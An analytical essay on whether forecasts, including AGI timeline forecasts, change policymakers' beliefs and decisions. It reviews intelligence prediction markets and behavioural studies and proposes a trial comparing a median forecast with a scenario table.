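A forecast affects a decision only if the decision maker sees it, understands it, changes a belief because of it, and then decides differently because of the new belief. A finance minister can read a careful forecast of economic growth, with its scenarios and ranges, and sign the same budget she would have signed without it. People often present evidence about one of these four stages as if it covered them all. A download shows only that somebody could have seen the forecast. Citation in a government report is slightly stronger evidence, but officials also cite forecasts to support decisions they have already made.

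Sometimes a forecast should change a decision maker's beliefs but not their decision. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on the date of AGI. They want governments to fund research and train specialists whatever the date. They think security measures should depend on what AI systems have shown they can do, and that help for displaced workers can mostly wait until officials see jobs disappearing. An official who accepts this could learn that the median forecast had moved from 2050 to 2040 and rightly change nothing. But the review also points out that retraining programs and better unemployment insurance take years to set up. A government that waits for job losses before starting them will be too late if the losses come quickly, so the forecast matters now for that decision.

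### Whether forecasts reach officials

The fullest record of forecast use comes from the American intelligence agencies, which opened a prediction market on their classified network in 2010. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so a price of 60 cents for a one-dollar contract implies a chance of about 60%. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on the agencies' market, which used points instead of money. One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in its whole existence.

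The market ended because no office would run it permanently, even though its forecasts had been more accurate than those in traditional reports. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, had helped to launch it. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, agreed to run it and then handed it back. IARPA did not consider running a permanent service part of its job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

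The agencies made even less use of a forecasting competition that IARPA funded from 2010 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, asked people directly for probabilities and gave more weight to those whose earlier forecasts had been more accurate. The agencies circulated its training materials to analysts, but none of the 25 people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put such forecasts into a finished report.

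The British government started a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. A year later it had about 200 regular forecasters, ranked only by accuracy, and 30 to 40 open questions. These figures show that the platform was active, as the American intelligence market also was, but not whether decision makers used its forecasts. In *Foreign powers are using prediction markets*, Ingber interviews Adam Siegel, whose company Cultivate Labs wrote the software for the American market. The examples range from Swedish help for Ukraine to Japan's lunar politics. Siegel is well placed to know what governments do with such software, but he also has a commercial interest in it because he sells it.

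The RAND Forecasting Initiative distinguishes between analysts, who want the results of individual questions, and senior officials, who want an overall picture. Its guide explains how to make forecasts usable but gives no example of someone using one to make a decision.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the AI 2027 forecast. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. A race with China is central to the plot of AI 2027, but people in Washington had been making the same argument for years, so his answer doesn't show that the scenario influenced him. Showing that would require a record of his views before he read it, or a decision he justified by citing it.

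The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, which is mainly for American policymakers, includes AI Impacts' survey, Metaculus and AI 2027. They thank Kokotajlo, among others, for comments. They rate the general shift toward earlier dates as a robust signal and specific years as a weak one, and they think it matters little operationally whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. RAND's advice therefore draws on the direction forecasts have moved and makes little use of the medians.

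The British Government Office for Science decided to replace its 2023 scenarios partly because of METR's results, which is the clearest documented effect on a government publication. But those results are measurements of existing AI systems, and such measurements are easier to accept than a panel's opinion about 2050.

### How officials interpret what they read

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. In their written advice to President Kennedy, they called this "a fair chance". Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the person who wrote the advice later said he had expected readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

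Experienced analysts can also read the same report and come away with very different ideas of what it predicts. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), five of them read 41 intelligence reports by teams of experts. For each of 99 questions, such as whether two armed groups would clash by a certain date, readers estimated the probability that the report implied. Of the 83 questions that at least two analysts answered, 22, or about a quarter, had estimates that differed by 50 percentage points or more.

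Numbers would have prevented this, but readers can also lose track of what a number refers to. The RAND review states in a footnote that Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, apparently confusing his most likely year with his median, as some journalists did. The footnote cites the post in which the AI Futures Project explained the difference. It would be correct if 2027 referred to his median from early 2024, but few readers would guess that. The review's summary also gives AI Impacts' date of 2047 without the condition that science continues undisrupted. If specialists writing about AGI forecasts drop these details, a minister with little time probably will too.

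### Whether reading a forecast changes beliefs

Stastny and Lehner's analysts also gave their own probability for each event before and after reading the report. When they changed their minds, they moved toward the forecast they saw in the report 153 times and away from it 37 times, so the reports influenced them. But their new estimates were more accurate than the old ones in only 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could be due to chance.

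| How the analyst's estimate moved | Became more accurate | Became less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the report's forecast | 72 | 81 |
| Away from the report's forecast | 32 | 5 |

In one case in the bottom row, an analyst began at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and then dropped to 25%. Stastny and Lehner conclude that readers could learn from a report's analysis of causes while rejecting its conclusion. That would be a strong argument for publishing reasons along with a forecast.

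Recent news could also explain the result. Before giving their final answers, the analysts had to estimate what each report implied given events since its publication. They moved toward this updated estimate in 179 of the 188 changes that could be compared with it. Some analysts may have corrected their answers because the exercise reminded them of the news. A comparison group that thought about recent events without reading a report would have helped separate the effect of the news from that of the reports.

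The study is better known for comparing the reports with the intelligence agencies' prediction market. The market's probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average, and the probabilities that analysts inferred from the reports were off by 42. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the analysts' own forecasts, made alone before reading the reports, were about as accurate as the market's, with an average squared error of 0.194 compared with 0.188. He suspected that people asked to extract a number from vague prose rely on their own opinion and add some noise, which would make the reports look less accurate than they were.

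In their reply, the researchers reported that analysts' interpretations correlated at 0.43 with their own opinions and at 0.26 with other analysts' opinions. Nobody could have copied a colleague's private opinion, so the 0.26 must come from both people thinking about the same events. That leaves about 12% of the variation in the interpretations (0.43² − 0.26²) for the analysts' own views to explain. The bias Mandel described seems real but fairly small.

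Mandel's figures also suggest that reading the reports helped. The analysts' average squared error fell from 0.194 to 0.150 afterwards, although he did not test that difference. The standard deviation printed beside the 0.150 is 0.355, which is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. The table probably contains a misprint; otherwise, the analysts ended up giving nearly every event a 0% or 100% chance. Five readers are too few to establish how much reading helps. It is clearer that people tend to follow a forecast even when doing so makes them no more accurate.

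Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville report in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023) that policymakers gave more weight to good news than to bad news and paid too little attention to how uncertain the evidence was. In their study, policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops estimated how well a program would work, saw research results, and estimated again. If policymakers treat AI forecasts the same way, they will pay too little attention to the range of 1.0% to 7.0% printed beside a growth forecast of 3.5%.

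In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave groups of American adults different dates for the arrival of AI that could transform the economy, some only a few years away and others decades away. The date made little difference to people's support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. The participants were members of the public who read a short text once, and officials with a budget to defend might react differently. But the result gives reason to doubt that moving the headline year from 2050 to 2035 will by itself create support for action.

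Officials may also ignore a panel because they are too sure of their own opinions. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found widespread overconfidence among 1,894 national security officials, and two minutes of training significantly reduced it. Training that short would fit at the start of almost any briefing. It improved the officials' own probability estimates, but we don't yet know whether it also makes them listen more to others.

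### Whether numbers and scenarios change decisions

Intelligence agencies have long been wary of numerical probabilities. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq avoided them because they "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages to express likelihood. The agencies worry that a minister who reads "65%" will think the analysts know more than they do, and will act too readily or stop asking questions.

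Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, ran an experiment with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people from an online panel. Seeing numbers instead of words made participants more cautious about risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, the opposite of what the agencies' view implied. The experiment measured choices as well as beliefs, though the choices were hypothetical.

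In the same experiments, people who had to state their estimates as percentages became more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate to begin with. One advantage of a scenario table is that a minister can replace the panel's probabilities with her own, but the experiments suggest that she should see the panel's first. They also suggest that a minister who is sure rapid progress has a 60% chance should check what a 30% chance would imply before she spends any money.

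Scenarios can also make decisions worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, asked people to forecast demand for a product and decide how much of it to make. Some saw only past demand, and others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. Those who read the scenarios made less accurate forecasts and chose production levels further from the best ones. They seemed to concentrate on whichever scenario fitted the latest figure, such as the optimistic one after a single good month. Someone who has just read about a record-breaking AI model could easily concentrate on the "rapid" row of a table in the same way.

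The comparison between sales forecasting and AI forecasting has limits. Past sales are a good guide to next month's, so a scenario adds little and can easily distract. AGI has no such record to forecast from. Hiding the scenarios also wouldn't necessarily keep people from changing the forecast. Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin note in *Supporting Judgment in Predictive Analytics* (2023) that people often adjust or override a computed forecast using their own judgment.

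*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming either the best or the worst case. Their forecasts were more extreme if they had also seen the opposite case. What someone expects from rapid AI progress should not depend on whether she has also read about slow progress. If LEAP's panelists considered the slow and rapid scenarios together, the contrast may explain some of the fivefold difference in their risk estimates. An organizer can test for this effect by giving part of the panel only one of the scenarios.

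The best evidence that information can change a government's decisions comes from outside forecasting. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort et al., 2021) reports that telling Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to start using such letters. Mayors can act on that research the next day and cheaply, whereas a forecast such as a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 does not imply any particular action.

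A forecast can be very influential when people can tell from it what to do. Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation about steady progress in computer chips, became the baseline for the American semiconductor industry's planning. According to Sarma and colleagues, Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up. Each company also knew what its next chip had to achieve and by when. A median date for AGI doesn't give a government a comparable goal, deadline or known consequence of failure.

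### Why officials leave forecasts unused

According to RAND's review, forecasts are neglected partly because officials want to know how their decisions would affect outcomes, and most forecasts don't cover that. The summary presents this as an established fact but cites no source. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had worked in national security, half of them for 12 years or more, and these interviews allow a rough comparison with other explanations.

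| Explanation | Share of interviewees | A typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office is responsible, and analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts |
| Lack of interest | 56% | A probability doesn't help anyone choose what to do |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | The percentages are too "squishy" to act on |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Analysts have no time for another tool |
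| Lack of transparency | 8% | Nobody can see how the forecast came about |

The low figure in the last row is weak evidence that stated assumptions hardly matter to officials. The percentages come from answers to a question about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programs, which invites people to talk about budgets and sponsors. When the researchers asked what should accompany a crowd's forecast in an intelligence report, most people wanted an explanation of the method. Others wanted to know who had taken part, how accurate earlier forecasts had been, or what evidence supported the forecast.

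The categories also overlap. One interviewee said that officials struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which the platforms did not systematically provide. The researchers discuss his complaint under lack of interest, although it is equally about transparency. With only 25 interviewees, each answer accounts for four percentage points, so reclassifying a few such cases would change the table noticeably. All the interviewees knew the platforms, and many had connections to forecasting projects, so they may have judged the forecasts more favorably than a typical official would.

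Some of the interviews support RAND's explanation. One interviewee argued that most major foreign policy decisions don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%, and another thought the platforms had made analysis more accurate without making it more useful. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser give an example of the missing information. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". But President Obama needed to know how much the soldiers would raise the chance of success, and whether that increase justified sending them.

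RAND's explanation is incomplete. McChrystal's report got the president's attention without estimating the effects of his choices, and officials read ordinary intelligence reports every day even though these often don't estimate such effects either. A traditional report has an office that must write it and a place in somebody's morning briefing, and the prediction market had neither.

Research on American cities also suggests that existing routines affect whether cities use evidence. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examined what cities did after testing new wording for their letters to residents. The cities adopted the tested changes only 27% of the time, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. Adoption was 67% when the city had already been sending that kind of letter and 12% when the letter was new. A panel may therefore achieve more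 by getting one line into an existing budget document than by publishing an excellent separate report.

Distrust plausibly explains some of the neglect. In 2003 the Pentagon announced a Policy Analysis Market for forecasting events in the Middle East, then cancelled it a day later after senators accused the Pentagon of planning to let people bet on terrorism. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* (2026) argues that the scandal held back prediction markets in intelligence work even though later CIA research was favorable. Samotin and colleagues interviewed an analyst who had assumed that the people using the forecasting platforms were bored and had no real job. Publishing a track record could reduce this distrust, at least for short-term questions.

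Deniability is harder to measure, because few people will admit to an interviewer that they prefer vague advice. One interviewee speculated that middle managers feared that numbers would leave a record of who had been wrong. The same could be true of ministers. Someone who does nothing after being told there is a 14% chance of rapid AI progress will look worse afterwards than someone who was told that "a range of outcomes is possible". If this is a major reason officials don't use forecasts, stating forecasts more clearly will make some officials less willing to receive them.

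Timing may matter too, but the percentages don't measure it because it wasn't one of the five explanations. A panel forecasting AI usually publishes when its survey is finished, which may be a month after a budget closes.

The interviewees' favorite remedy was a senior sponsor. Most who complained about lack of interest thought that one powerful official asking for the forecasts would be enough, since analysts would then have a reason to supply them. Sixty percent also supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement, while others feared that this would become a formality. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, had already recommended that organizations build predictions into their decision making and have offices' own strategy teams make them. The intelligence market closed three years later because it had no office to run it.

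RAND's explanation and the bureaucratic one probably work together. A forecast needs a sponsor to become part of routine planning, and a busy official is more likely to sponsor one that bears on a choice she has to make. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasts rarely enter planning without direction from senior officials. An organizer who wants a government to use a survey could start by asking one official which decision is coming up and when, then write at least one question about what that decision would change. Forecasts for each scenario can't replace that question because they don't estimate a policy's effects.

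### A trial of a median against a scenario table

None of this shows whether officials make better decisions with a scenario table than with only a median. A trial could test this using an imaginary country, so that participants are not misled about what real forecasters believe.

Each official reads a short briefing and advises the finance ministry on two decisions. The first is whether to spend £2 billion now on a retraining system that would save £20 billion if AI progress is rapid and nothing if it isn't. The system is worth buying if the chance of rapid progress is above 10%. The second decision is how much tax revenue to expect next year. Every official gets the same estimate from the tax office, and the AI scenarios should not affect this decision.

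| Group | What its briefing contains | Expected saving from retraining | Worth £2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Median growth forecast of 2.5% | Unknown | Unknown |
| B | The median and three scenarios, with rapid progress at 14% | £2.8 billion | Yes |
| C | The median and three scenarios, with rapid progress at 4% | £0.8 billion | No |
| D | The median and three scenarios, without probabilities | Unknown | Unknown |

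The main comparison is between groups B and C, because their briefings differ only in the probabilities. If officials use the assumptions they are given, B should buy the system much more often than C. If the two groups buy it equally often, the officials are responding to the stories without using the probabilities. Comparing A with B alone would prove little, because B might buy the system more often only because its members had read a dramatic description of rapid progress. Group D would show what happens when a publisher leaves the probabilities out. The revenue estimates would reveal any harm of the kind that Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal found. If the scenario groups' estimates are further from the tax office's than group A's are, the table is distracting them.

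The organizers would also have to measure whether participants understood and believed the forecast. Everyone would estimate the chance of rapid progress after reading the briefing. Only half of each group should also estimate it beforehand, because being asked for an estimate can itself make people think harder. Participants would then answer a few questions about the briefing, such as whether the 14% refers to the scenario or to economic growth. Someone who misreads the figure and someone who reads it correctly but doesn't believe it may give the same bad advice, but only the first would benefit from a clearer table. Group A's briefing should include enough neutral text to take as long to read as the others.

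The trial needs about 680 officials, or 170 per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% of one group buying the system and 45% of another, at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with 407 people, the number of professionals in the 2017 experiment, would be likely to detect only differences of about 19 points or more. Friedman recruited 1,894 officials for his later study, so recruiting 680 is realistic.

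Researchers could then run a field version that follows real decisions. They would send some offices the median and others the table in a briefing the offices already receive, and a year later count the contingency plans each office had adopted. Whoever counts the plans should not know which version an office received. Some of the tables could also include an estimate of what a particular policy would achieve, and some a note from a senior official asking for a response. The policy estimate should increase use if RAND is right about why forecasts go unused, and the note should increase it if the interviewees are right.

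National governments have too few offices for this trial. With 20 offices receiving each version, it would probably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more. Local governments would be a better place to start, because there are thousands of them, many run their own training and employment programs, and the Brazilian experiment showed that their leaders sometimes act on what researchers tell them.
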